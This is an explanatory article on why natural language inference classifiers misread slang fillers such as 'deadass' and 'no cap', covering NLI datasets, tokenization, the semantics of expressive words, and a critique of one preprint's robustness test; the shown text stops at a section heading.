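# Why natural language inference models misread internet slang such as "deadass" and "no cap"

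## What is natural language inference, and how does a model learn to do it?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another sentence, the premise. Language models do this well on edited English and less well on the English of text messages. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) gives an example in which the premise describes two young boys of opposing teams playing football in protective uniforms. The hypothesis is "boys play football deadass", where "deadass" is slang for "seriously" or "I mean it". The hypothesis follows from the premise because "deadass" doesn't change the claim that boys are playing football, but the model classified the hypothesis as false.

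Aluguvelly does not give the model's prediction for the same pair without the slang word, so this one case cannot show that "deadass" caused the mistake. A comparison over 9,842 pairs provides stronger evidence. Adding such a word or phrase lowered one small model's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

### The three labels

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false given the premise, and neutral if the premise is not enough to determine whether it is true or false. The football pair is an entailment, but the model labelled it a contradiction.

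In practice, the labels mean what the writers of the training examples took them to mean. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), one of the two datasets Aluguvelly used. They showed online workers a photo's caption and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

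The third caption is false only if both sentences describe the same scene, since some pets could be on a couch while two other dogs run through a field. Bowman and colleagues designed the task so that workers would assume a single scene. They illustrate the problem with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other if they describe the same sinking but are neutral if they describe two. A hypothesis in SNLI can therefore be labeled "contradiction" just because it doesn't fit the premise's scene, even when the two sentences are logically consistent.

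People also disagree about the labels. For about 57,000 of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more judgements in addition to the original writer's. At least three of the five people agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three people labelled the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. The "right" label is the majority's choice, so some of the errors counted in any accuracy figure are only disagreements with the majority.

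### From a pretrained encoder to three probabilities

Aluguvelly's two main models, ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million), are both encoders. An encoder is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each token's vector depends on the whole sequence, including the tokens that come after it.

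Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a great deal of text and no labels. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original method, which selects 15% of the tokens at random, masks most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the surrounding words. RoBERTa uses the same task but trains for longer on more text. In *ELECTRA* (2020), a second network swaps plausible substitutes into the text, and the encoder learns to tell which tokens are original. These tasks teach the network which words go together, but none of them explicitly teaches entailment.

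The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the encoder into an NLI classifier. Devlin and colleagues pack the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator token between the two sentences. The encoder processes all of it together, so every word of the hypothesis can affect the representation of every word of the premise. The final vector at the classification token, call it $\mathbf{c}$, then stands for the pair as a whole. A new matrix $W$ with one row per label converts it into three scores:

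$$\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{c}, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{3 \times H}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the vector. In the smaller BERT model, $H$ is 768, so the new part has $3 \times 768 = 2{,}304$ weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder. The classifier relies almost entirely on what the encoder learned in pretraining.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

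$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

If a classifier gives invented scores of 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 1.0 for contradiction, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23, and the answer is entailment. An extra word might lower the entailment score to 1.4 and raise the contradiction score to 1.8. The probabilities would then be about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.51, and the answer would change to contradiction. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the three probabilities always sum to one. The classifier has no fourth output to indicate that a sentence contains a word it can't interpret, so an unfamiliar word that changes the differences between scores can only change the probabilities of the three labels.

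During fine-tuning, the program computes a loss, $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as it falls towards zero. The program then adjusts every weight, in both the encoder and $W$, to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for the other two, so each step pushes the correct score up and the others down, in proportion to how wrong the model was.

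Fine-tuning corrects the model only through the labelled pairs. If a slang word such as "deadass" never occurs in them, fine-tuning never penalises the model for how it reacts to the word. The classifier's treatment of the word is then a by-product of what the model learned about it in pretraining and of how fine-tuning changed its treatment of other words.

NLI classifiers also have uses beyond benchmarks. A fact-checking system can take a source passage as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis, and accept the claim only if entailment is the most probable label. The same classifier can sort text into categories for which it has no training examples. The system treats the text as the premise, turns each category into a hypothesis such as "This text is about sport", and picks the category with the highest entailment probability. NLI classifiers are attractive largely because they are fast.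 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a paper on fast alternatives to large language models, describes the same design (with a constant added to each score) as producing all the class probabilities in one pass through the network.

### How a tokenizer handles a word it has never stored

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, using a fixed list of strings called the vocabulary. Each entry has an ID number that determines which vector goes into the encoder. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokSuite* that most tokenizers work like compressors, giving common words their own tokens and splitting rarer ones into pieces. Which words count as common depends on the text from which the tokenizer learned its vocabulary. Their example is the typo "teh", which is more likely to have its own token if that text was raw web pages than if it was carefully edited.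 By the same reasoning, "deadass" is more likely to be split into pieces if the tokenizer learned from carefully edited text.

ELECTRA uses a tokenizer called WordPiece, with about 30,000 entries. It splits the text at spaces and punctuation, then finds the longest opening stretch of each word that matches an entry, cuts there, and repeats on what remains (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, 2020). Entries that can only continue a word begin with two hash signs.

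Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a course chapter from a company that maintains widely used software for these models, uses a toy vocabulary with ten entries: `b`, `h`, `p`, `##g`, `##n`, `##s`, `##u`, `##gs`, `hu` and `hug`. WordPiece splits "hugs" into `hug` + `##s` and "bugs" into `b` + `##u` + `##gs`. The first two letters of "bum" also match entries, but no entry covers the "m", so WordPiece replaces the whole word with [UNK], the placeholder for unknown input.

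With a real vocabulary, English words rarely become [UNK], but emoji often do. If the vocabulary has neither a football emoji nor a dog emoji, both become the same [UNK], and the encoder cannot tell them apart.

RoBERTa uses a different method, byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE). Ordinary BPE starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in its training text, merges that pair into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* gives an example in which "hug" occurs ten times and "pug" and "hugs" five times each. "u" and "g" are neighbours 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" is the first merge. The byte-level version starts from the 256 possible values of a byte. Computers store every character, including emoji, as one or more bytes, so this version can encode any input without using [UNK].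 Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, chose a vocabulary of 50,000 such units for this reason, although it did slightly worse on some tasks in early experiments.

In the preprint, Aluguvelly describes the slang words as "fully in-vocabulary" for both models because none of them produces [UNK]. That doesn't show that each word has its own token, with a vector that pretraining could fit to the word's meaning. RoBERTa's tokenizer never produces [UNK] for any string. ELECTRA's avoids it for nearly anything in plain English letters, because a WordPiece vocabulary normally includes the single letters and can spell a word out if necessary.

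Even ordinary words can lack a token of their own. The documentation of PaddleNLP, another software library, shows a BERT tokenizer cutting "puppeteer" into `puppet` and `##eer`. That split happens to be helpful, since a puppeteer works with puppets. If a tokenizer cut "deadass" into "dead" and "ass", the pieces would be misleading, though Aluguvelly does not show the actual splits.

The preprint gives indirect evidence that RoBERTa splits slang into more pieces than ordinary words. Adding one slang word or phrase to each example raises the average number of pieces per word from 1.153 to 1.174, which can happen only if the added words average more pieces than the rest. If the figure covers premise and hypothesis together, SNLI's mean sentence lengths imply very roughly one and a half pieces per added word. That estimate does not fit with every slang word having its own token.

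Most common tokenizers split text at spaces first, so even "New York" cannot be a single token, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out. The encoder therefore receives "no cap" (meaning "no lie") as "no" and then "cap", and has to build any interpretation of the phrase from the vectors of two words that usually mean something else.

### Slang as a distribution shift

Slang can enter a sentence in two ways. In slang substitution, an informal word replaces a standard one, as when "I am going to call my friend tomorrow" becomes "I am gonna call my homie tomorrow". A model that can't interpret "homie" loses part of the stated fact. A filler token is added to the sentence, as when "Someone is near the water" becomes "Someone is near the water no cap". All the original words remain, so a model could get the right answer by ignoring "no cap". Substitution did far less damage than filler tokens in Aluguvelly's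 tests, though one might expect the opposite.

The set-ups also differ in where the slang goes. Aluguvelly substituted slang in both the premise and the hypothesis but added fillers only to the end of the hypothesis, so the filler never has a counterpart in the premise. This resembles fact-checking, where a user's claim is the hypothesis, more than sorting product reviews by topic, where the user's text is the premise.

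Both edits are meant to create a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it gets in use. Write $x$ for a premise–hypothesis pair and $y$ for its correct label. In the kind of shift at issue here, which statisticians call covariate shift, the inputs change and the correct labelling does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

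The first condition is easy to accept, since pairs that end in "deadass" are common enough in some people's messages and, Aluguvelly reports, absent from the training data. The second condition justifies calling the model's changed answer a mistake. If the word altered what the hypothesis claims, the correct label might change too, in which case the model would be right to change its answer.

Counting training examples cannot establish the second condition, because no labelled pair in the training data contains "deadass". The condition requires an argument that the edit is label-preserving, meaning that the pair has the same correct label before and after. Naik and colleagues have such an argument for adding the phrase "and true is true". Joining a sentence to something that is true in every possible situation does not change the sentence's truth conditions. In logical notation, $h \land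 \text{True} = h$, so the premise still implies whatever it implied about $h$. "Deadass" is not a statement, so this proof does not apply to it directly. The argument for "deadass" has to come from what English speakers use the word to do.

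## Do "deadass" and "no cap" change what a sentence entails?

The three NLI labels describe how $P$, the set of situations in which the premise is true, relates to $H$, the set in which the hypothesis is true. The premise entails the hypothesis if $P \subseteq H$, contradicts it if the sets don't overlap, and is neutral if only part of $P$ lies inside $H$. If adding a word to the hypothesis leaves $H$ unchanged, the label stays the same for every premise.

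Some added words shrink the set of situations in which a sentence is true. "The man is extremely tired" is true in fewer situations than "The man is tired". The premise "The man is slightly tired" entails the shorter sentence and contradicts the longer one. Shrinking the set can move a label from entailment to neutral or contradiction, or from neutral to contradiction, but never towards entailment. The errors that Aluguvelly recorded after adding filler tokens lean towards contradiction, so if a filler shrank the set for the hypothesis, some of them would not be errors. Aluguvelly assumes that this never happens. The preprint describes all nine fillers as adding "no propositional content", meaning that they leave $H$ unchanged.

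### What a sentence asserts and what it only conveys

In linguistics, a sentence's at-issue content is the part the speaker puts forward as fact. In "The damn dog is on the couch", the at-issue content is that the dog is on the couch. "Damn" conveys annoyance, but the sentence is true whenever the dog is on the couch, whether or not the speaker is annoyed.

The linguist Christopher Potts developed the best-known theory of such words. His earlier work treated their meaning as a conventional implicature, a commitment that comes with the word but is not part of what the sentence asserts. In *The expressive dimension*, he adds an "expressive setting" to the context of a conversation, and words like "damn" and "bastard" change this setting as soon as someone utters them. He keeps descriptive content in a separate dimension, so a sentence with an expressive word has a pair of meanings, $\langle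 H, E \rangle$. For "boys play football deadass", $H$ would be the situations in which boys play football, and $E$ would be that the speaker is serious.

If the writer's seriousness were part of the claim, the hypothesis would mean "boys play football and I am serious about that". A photo caption gives no information about whether the writer of the hypothesis is serious, so under a strict reading every entailment pair would become neutral.

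*Expressive presuppositions* offers a more conservative account of expressive words than Potts's, treating them as presuppositions about the speaker's state of mind that the speaker satisfies just by using the word. The choice between these accounts doesn't affect NLI, since $H$ is the same on both. It does matter for NLI whether one word can contribute to both $H$ and $E$. Potts's system doesn't allow this, but Gutzmann (2011), in *Expressive modifiers & mixed expressives*, argues that such words exist. If "deadass" or "lowkey" is one of them, part of its meaning belongs to the claim.

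Even a purely expressive word can lead a listener to infer facts. Potts (2013), in *Expressives and the limits of compositionality*, lists "damn good" among expressives that contribute only pragmatically. Yet "a road is damn long" usually suggests a longer road than "a road is long". According to Beltrama, in *From Totally Dark to Totally Old. The Formal Semantics of Subjectification*, the usual explanation is that the extra length is a side effect, which the listener infers from the speaker's strong feelings about the road's length.

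### Where "deadass" and "no cap" come from

Linguists have studied the "-ass" in "deadass" separately. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English from which much internet slang comes, speakers attach "-ass" to an adjective or noun, as in "get all that ugly-ass junk out of here". Irwin (2015), in *Expressive meaning in an AAE attributive construction*, argues that "-ass" is a word-forming element like "-ish" or "-y", and an expressive in Potts's sense. "Ugly-ass junk" would then be true of exactly the same junk as "ugly junk". Bengtson (2021), in *Post-Intensifying*, gives "a grown-ass man" a meaning close to "a very grown man", so "-ass" seems more like a change of degree there.

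Irwin's conclusion does not apply directly to "boys play football deadass", because Irwin studied "-ass" in phrases that modify a noun, and no noun follows "deadass" here. "Deadass" also has a history separate from the suffix's.

The older adverb "deadass" expresses degree. Green's Dictionary of Slang, under *dead-ass adv.2*, defines it as "completely, wholly, utterly" and quotes "deadass tired", "dead-ass broke" and "dead-ass wrong". Dictionary.com's slang guide to *deadass* dates this use to the 1950s and 1960s and places the sense "seriously" in New York City slang of the late 1990s and 2000s. It suggests that the newer sense may have come from shortening "deadass serious" or may have developed from "completely". Merriam-Webster's *deadass* entry dates the first known use of the "seriously" sense to 1963, decades earlier, so the dictionaries disagree on when the meaning changed.

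*Deadass* is still used to express degree. Dictionary.com's main entry defines it first as "genuinely, sincerely, or truly" and second as "very or extremely", as in "I'm deadass scared of clowns". Aluguvelly's gloss, "seriously, I mean it", covers only the first sense.

"No cap" has a simpler range of meanings. Merriam-Webster's *no cap* defines it as "genuinely; truthfully" and traces it to AAE, where it appeared in Atlanta hip-hop lyrics by the early 2010s. It comes from an older AAE verb, "to cap", meaning to boast, exaggerate, lie or insult. "Capping" is also a name for the ritual exchange of insults in the dozens, a Black word game. Dictionary.com's *no cap* dates the verb's "brag" or "lie" sense to the early 1900s and records the full phrase on Twitter by 2012.

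Merriam-Webster's *Words We're Watching* reports that the rapper Offset, whose group Migos helped popularise "no cap", explains the phrase as "I'm dead serious". "Deadass" and "no cap" therefore mean nearly the same thing, though "deadass" comes from a word for "completely" and "no cap" from a word for lying.

### Denial, negation and questions

Linguists have studied a close relative of "deadass" in more detail: "totally". Beltrama separates its uses by what the word intensifies. In "The tank is totally full", it intensifies the degree of fullness. In "We totally won the game!", it intensifies the speaker's commitment to having won. Beltrama writes the second use roughly as

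$$\mu(p)(s) = \max(\mu)$$

where $p$ is the claim, $s$ is the speaker, and $\mu(p)(s)$ measures how strongly the speaker stands behind the claim. The formula sets commitment to its maximum and leaves $p$ alone. In a corpus of American English running from 1810 to 2010, Beltrama found the degree use from the earliest texts onwards and the commitment use only from about 1980. "Deadass" seems to have made the same journey.

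Three tests help separate the two uses. The sentences with "deadass" and "no cap" below are invented, and the judgements about them extend the pattern Beltrama describes for "totally".

Denying a sentence can show whether a word is part of its claim. A listener can answer "The room was totally dark" with "That's not true, it was only almost dark", so the degree is part of the claim. The same is true of the old sense of "deadass", since a listener can answer "I'm deadass tired" with "That's false, you're only a bit tired". But if someone says "Boys play football deadass", "That's false" can only mean that boys don't play football, not that they do play but the speaker isn't serious. "No cap" behaves the same way. A listener who doubts the speaker's honesty has to challenge it differently, for instance by saying "you're capping".

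Negating a sentence doesn't negate the seriousness that "deadass" or "no cap" adds. One of Merriam-Webster's examples comes from a journalist who stood in front of Ivanka Trump in a Starbucks queue and "deadass didn't notice", which means she seriously didn't notice. Likewise, "The boys aren't playing football, no cap" is an emphatic denial that they are playing. In its degree sense, however, "dead-ass" means "completely" and the negation does apply to it, so "He isn't dead-ass broke" denies only that he is completely broke. He could still be short of money.

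This test can mislead because a word can sound odd under negation and still have factual content. Beltrama found no corpus examples of commitment "totally" inside a negation, and "The man isn't lowkey tired" sounds strange. But *M-modifiers, attenuation and polarity sensitivity* (Solt and Wilson, 2021) shows that "somewhat" and "kind of" also resist negation, although both affect how much of a quality a sentence claims. Solt and Wilson attribute this resistance to competition with the simpler sentence that has no modifier.

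**Questions.** Adding "no cap" to "Are the boys playing football?" requests an honest answer, but "yes" still means only that they are playing. Dictionary.com likewise lists "Deadass?" on its own as a way to ask for confirmation. In the older sense of "deadass", however, "Is he deadass broke?" is a question about how poor he is. The question test is the least reliable of the three. Beltrama's theory predicts that commitment "totally" should sound wrong in questions, and the historical corpus contained no such questions, but the native speakers Beltrama consulted accepted them.

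"Deadass" in the sense of "seriously" and "no cap" both pass, so the assumption $H' = H$ is reasonable for them. The assumption is less secure when "deadass" comes directly before an adjective. In the test pairs it comes last, where the degree reading is harder to get.

But that position creates a smaller problem. "Seriously, boys play football" is a comment on the statement, while "Boys play football seriously" describes how they play. A reader who knows "deadass" only from the gloss "seriously" could take the edited caption in the second way and reasonably label it neutral, since a photo of boys in uniforms doesn't show how earnest they are. "For real" is ambiguous in a similar way, because playing football for real can mean playing an actual match. The dictionaries' definitions fit the comment on the statement better, but the edited captions have no comma to signal that reading.

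### The nine fillers

Aluguvelly's program picks one of nine fillers at random for each pair. The two right-hand columns of this table are based on the dictionary evidence and the three tests, not on a survey.

| Filler | Gloss in Aluguvelly | What it can modify | Would a careful reader keep the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deadass | seriously, I mean it | Commitment; degree before an adjective | Yes, in nearly all captions |
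| no cap | no lie, for real | Commitment | Yes |
| tbh | to be honest | The speaker's candour | Yes |
| frfr | for real for real | Commitment | Yes |
| on god | I swear, I'm serious | Commitment | Yes |
| real talk | honestly speaking | The speaker's candour | Yes |
| lowkey | kind of, somewhat | Degree, manner or commitment | Not always |
| highkey | very much, definitely | Degree or commitment | Not always |
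| bet | agreed, understood | Nothing; it answers another speaker | Probably, if the reader can make sense of it |

Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, traces "on god" to African American usage of the early 2000s and explains it as short for "I swear to God". Swearing to a false statement doesn't make it true, so "The pets are sitting on a couch on god" still contradicts a premise about dogs running through a field.

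"Lowkey" is the most doubtful of the nine. The preprint's slang substitutions replace "kind of" with "kinda", which Aluguvelly justifies by saying that the two are equivalent in meaning. This implies that "kind of" has a meaning that an edit should preserve. But the gloss for "lowkey" is also "kind of, somewhat", and Aluguvelly treats adding "lowkey" as adding nothing to a sentence's meaning.

The linguist Laurence Horn (2025) described two uses of "lowkey" in *Query on "low(-)key"*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In "I'm low-key happy about it", Horn takes it to mean "kind of" or "somewhat", often with a hint that the speaker is reluctant to admit it. In "Lowkey, can we eat outside?" it weakens the speaker's commitment, making the question a tentative suggestion. Horn compares these to the two uses of "totally". Zimmer (2025) recalled in the same thread that "lowkey"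 had been a nominee in the society's 2015 Word of the Year vote and that *American Speech* had covered both "lowkey" and "highkey" in February 2016.

The degree use of "lowkey" changes labels in ordinary cases. *Low-Key Slang*, from the language radio programme A Way with Words, reports that a professor's students use "I was low-key lost in class today" to mean "sort of lost". The premise "A student has no idea what the lecturer is talking about" entails "The student is lost". However, "The student is lowkey lost" is at best an understatement, and a strict annotator might reject it.

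"Lowkey" can also describe how someone does something. In *Lowkey*, the linguist Gretchen McCulloch calls a tweeted photograph a great illustration of what doing something lowkey looks like. Its subjects seem to be trying to get a waiter's attention without waving or calling out. Used this way, the word describes something a camera can record. One of Aluguvelly's sample edits changes a caption about two dogs running outside so that it ends with "lowkey". If that means the dogs are running discreetly, a premise that only mentions running no longer entails the edited caption.

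Some evidence suggests that "lowkey" is losing its meaning at the start of a sentence. Danielle Brown, then a student at Michigan State University, gave people sentences with "lowkey" and asked them to choose a replacement. When the word came first, they often chose discourse particles such as "well", according to MSU Socio Lab's *A lowkey presentation at American Dialect Society*. That supports treating an initial "lowkey" as a filler. Aluguvelly puts "lowkey" at the end of the sentence, where Brown's result may not hold.

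The gloss of "highkey" includes both a degree ("very much") and a commitment ("definitely"). "The man is tired highkey" could mean that he is very tired, which is a stronger claim and so can move a label towards contradiction. A hypothesis like "boys play football" has no quality for the word to intensify, so "definitely" is the more natural reading.

"Bet", by contrast, is a reply to another speaker. If one person says "Meet me at six" and another says "Bet", the second has agreed to the plan. A caption has no earlier speaker to agree with, so "Boys play football bet" is more likely to make a reader think of gambling than agreement. A careful annotator would probably ignore "bet" as a stray word and keep the label, but then the pair tests whether a model tolerates a typing error more than whether it knows slang.

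If the draw is uniform, each filler appears in about 1,094 of the 9,842 SNLI test pairs, and the three doubtful ones, "lowkey", "highkey" and "bet", together appear in about 3,280. ELECTRA's net loss of nine points amounts to roughly 870 pairs. Aluguvelly doesn't report accuracy for each filler, so the preprint doesn't show how the loss divides among them. For wrong labels on the three doubtful words to explain all of it, accuracy on those pairs would have to fall by about 27 points while the other six words did no harm on balance. That's hard to believe, because many captions describe plain actions that don't come in degrees, but it's quite possible that wrong labels explain a smaller part of the loss.

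People could settle this by labelling the edited pairs, but the preprint reports no human check. A useful check would give some annotators the original pair and others the edited version, then compare how often each group agreed with the dataset's label. The original pairs are necessary because Bowman and colleagues found that people often disagree about SNLI pairs without slang. At least some of the annotators would also have to use these words themselves. In the Michigan State lab, hardly anyone over 30 accepted sentences with adverbial "lowkey" as grammatical.

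### Would anyone write "deadass" under a photo?

Adding slang to a caption can leave its label unchanged but produce a sentence that nobody would write. Merriam-Webster notes that "no cap" often comes at the end of a statement, as in "That was the best pizza ever, no cap", so "Someone is near the water no cap" puts the phrase in a normal place. "Deadass" is less natural there. In the examples that Merriam-Webster, Dictionary.com and Green's give for the adverb, it opens the sentence ("Deadass I've watched that Black Panther trailer at least 15 times") or comes before the words it emphasises ("I deadass met Beyoncé at that concert"). None ends a full statement with a bare "deadass", as "boys play football deadass" does. A few dictionary examples can't show that speakers never do this, but they suggest that it isn't typical.

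The flatness of the captions is a bigger obstacle. *Totally Between Subjectivity and Discourse. Exploring the Pragmatic Side of Intensification* (Beltrama, 2018) reports three acceptability studies, which found that people use "totally" to express commitment to a claim only when the listener might not accept it, for instance because it is subjective or outlandish. "The Bulls will totally make the playoffs" fits because someone could easily disagree.

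Brown and Morgan Momberg found a similar pattern for "lowkey" at the start of a sentence. They asked 52 people to rate it in fictional scenarios, including one in which everybody is eating lasagna. It sounded best with an unpopular opinion ("Lowkey this lasagna tastes awful"), less good with a popular one, and worst with a plain fact that could be an SNLI caption ("Lowkey everyone is eating lasagna").

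Slang dictionary entries support the same conclusion for the other words. A 2003 Urban Dictionary entry that Know Your Meme's *Deadass* reproduces describes "deadass" as a reply people give when someone questions their truthfulness. Merriam-Webster notes that the statements people mark with "no cap" are often deliberate exaggerations. People add these words when they expect doubt, and a statement that someone is near the water would rarely raise any.

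An annotator who read "Someone is near the water no cap" might wonder why the writer was insisting. But the sentence would be true in the same situations without "no cap", so the label should stand. The unnatural phrasing matters more for what the test results can predict about real messages. Aluguvelly motivates the work with a product review, "the jacket fits great no cap", where the phrase is natural because another buyer might dispute the opinion. The test instead adds the phrase to thousands of plain descriptions of photographs.

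## How formal is the text these models learn from?

A model could learn how to treat "no cap" from the unlabelled text used in pretraining or from the labelled pairs used in fine-tuning. Aluguvelly attributes the errors on fillers to fine-tuning, arguing that SNLI and MultiNLI contain "only formal, edited text". This fairly describes most of the premises. But about a fifth of MultiNLI's training premises come from phone calls, as Aluguvelly mentions in the same preprint, and ordinary online workers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets.

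### SNLI: literal descriptions of photographs

Almost all of SNLI's premises come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. Online workers wrote the captions in an earlier project, describing photos they hadn't taken. Bowman and colleagues preferred these captions because they describe scenes literally, unlike the ones people give their own photos, such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula". People are also more likely to use slang when captioning their own photos.

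About 2,500 workers then wrote the hypotheses. Aluguvelly states that they were told to write grammatical sentences, but the instructions that Bowman and colleagues print don't require this, and the accompanying FAQ allowed bare noun phrases. The workers still wrote fairly standard English, which Bowman and colleagues describe as largely fluent and correctly spelled, though often without capitals or punctuation. The missing comma in "boys play football deadass" is therefore normal for SNLI, even if the word "deadass" isn't.

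The hypotheses are also short, averaging 8.3 tokens against 14.1 for the premises, and the dataset contains only 37,026 different words. The task didn't require emphasis, so workers had little reason to use a word like "deadass".

### MultiNLI: phone calls in the premises, standard English in the hypotheses

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI to cover more kinds of English than photo captions. It has ten genres, but only five of them appear in the training set:

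| Training genre | Source of the premises | Training pairs | Premises that parse as sentences | Hypotheses that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Stories and novels, 1912–2010 | 77,348 | 94% | 97% |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases | 77,350 | 90% | 97% |
| Slate | Magazine articles, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 94% | 98% |
| Telephone | Calls from 1990 or 1991 | 83,348 | 71% | 97% |
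| Travel | Berlitz guides, early 2000s | 77,350 | 97% | 98% |

The other five genres, which include face-to-face conversations and fundraising letters, appear only in the development and test sets. Aluguvelly describes MultiNLI as spanning ten genres, but the preprint uses the "matched" evaluation set, which covers the same five genres as the training set.

None of the ten genres is social media. The training sources with stated dates all end by 2010, so their premises are older than the 2012 Twitter use of "no cap" that Dictionary.com records. The workers who wrote the hypotheses could have known the phrase, since Williams and colleagues downloaded most of the source text in December 2016.

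The last two columns show how often an automatic parser analysed a text as a complete sentence, which is only a rough measure of formality. One premise in the training examples on Hugging Face starts "hm yeah i i enjoy volleyball" and breaks off after "i end up just", yet the parser analysed it as a complete sentence. Only 74% of SNLI's premises were analysed as complete sentences, partly because many of the captions are noun phrases. The telephone row still shows that workers who read fragments of conversation responded almost entirely with full sentences.

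In one of those training examples, the speaker starts with "yeah", wishes something were "a little more convenient convenient to do", and ends with "you know". The worker wrote the entailed hypothesis, "I want it to be easier to do", without the fillers or the repeated word, so a model has to disregard them to get the label right.

MultiNLI's design strengthens this lesson. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so a filler in the premise occurs about equally often with all three labels:

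$$P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{"uh" in premise}) \approx \tfrac{1}{3}$$

In MultiNLI, premises containing "uh" appear about equally often with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. If a model predicted the same label every time it saw "uh" in a premise, it would be wrong about two times in three, and fine-tuning would correct it. A model trained on MultiNLI can therefore learn that "uh" and "you know" in a premise don't help predict the label.

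The words in the hypotheses aren't balanced in this way, because a worker chooses them with a particular label in mind. Hypotheses also seem to contain few fillers. In a sample of about 100 MultiNLI pairs on Hugging Face, twelve premises contain "uh" or "you know", but no hypotheses do. Aluguvelly's program adds fillers only to the hypothesis, whereas a model trained on MultiNLI learns about them mostly from premises.

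Some hypotheses are informal. In the same sample, the premise "thirty two years boy that's a long time" has the contradicting hypothesis "Man, thirty-two years is not a long time at all." The worker replaced one exclamation with another. Naik and colleagues also quote a MultiNLI sentence that ends in "yes": "They can change the tone of people's voice yes." These examples are too few to show how common such hypotheses are.

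A model also can't learn to delete a phrase wherever it occurs. Another telephone premise uses "you know" several times as filler in a complaint about unpredictable costs. The contradicting hypothesis is "You know exactly how much it will cost throughout the whole process." There, "you know" is literal and makes the sentence false. The model has to learn separately when each phrase is filler, and training on "you know" may not help it with "deadass".

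The phone calls may help more with slang substitution. The premise about costs contains "gonna", and one hypothesis in the sample of 100 contains "kinda". Aluguvelly's program uses both words as replacements, so at least some of its substitutions were already in the training data of the models trained on MultiNLI.

Conversational premises can still cause errors. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), which covers NLI in Burmese, gives an example in which the premise comes from telephone speech and repeats a word for "no". One model labelled the pair a contradiction, although the correct label was entailment. A second model, which also received a tag identifying the text as telephone speech, labelled it correctly. This one example was chosen to illustrate the tag's benefit, so it doesn't show how often the tag helps.

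MultiNLI also has few pairs from which a model could learn the difference between what a sentence asserts and what it only conveys. For *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020), annotators looked for pairs that depend on a presupposition (something a sentence takes for granted) or an implicature (something it suggests without asserting). Two or more annotators agreed on only eight presupposition pairs and three implicature pairs. They weren't looking for expressive words like "deadass", but a dataset with so few examples of these better-known kinds of meaning probably has few examples of expressives too.

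The hypotheses in MultiNLI are better described as ordinary standard English that nobody proofread than as "formal" or "edited" text, and "edited" is the harder word to defend. Naik and colleagues report that spelling errors occur often in the dataset, some made by the workers and some carried over from noisy source text. One hypothesis in the sample reads "Leadership with make a unified effort thanks to our work." Williams and colleagues describe the hypotheses as mostly fluent and correctly spelled, which can be true of a dataset this large even if it contains thousands of mistakes.

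### Do the nine fillers really never occur?

Aluguvelly states that none of the nine fillers appears in the SNLI or MultiNLI training data, but gives neither counts nor a search method. The claim is plausible for "deadass", "lowkey", "highkey", "tbh" and "frfr", which are rare outside informal writing. The other four strings can occur in ordinary English.

"Bet" is the most doubtful of these terms. People say "I bet" on the phone, and a travel guide might tell readers where to place a bet. A worker could easily write "The man has no cap" as a false caption for a photo of a man in a cap. A search that ignored capital letters could find "on god" in "relying on God", and "real talk" could appear in "there was no real talk of a merger".

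The sample of 100 pairs does not contain "bet", but it is much too small to show whether the training sets do. If the word occurred in one pair in a thousand, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 90% of the time, even though MultiNLI's training set would contain roughly 390 such pairs. A text search of the two training sets, about 943,000 pairs in total, would take minutes.

The weaker claim that none of the nine terms occurs as a filler is much more likely to be true. It is enough for Aluguvelly's argument, because literal uses wouldn't teach a model to ignore the slang. A model trained on "The man has no cap" with the label "contradiction" might even be more likely to misread "Someone is near the water no cap".

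### What the encoders read before fine-tuning

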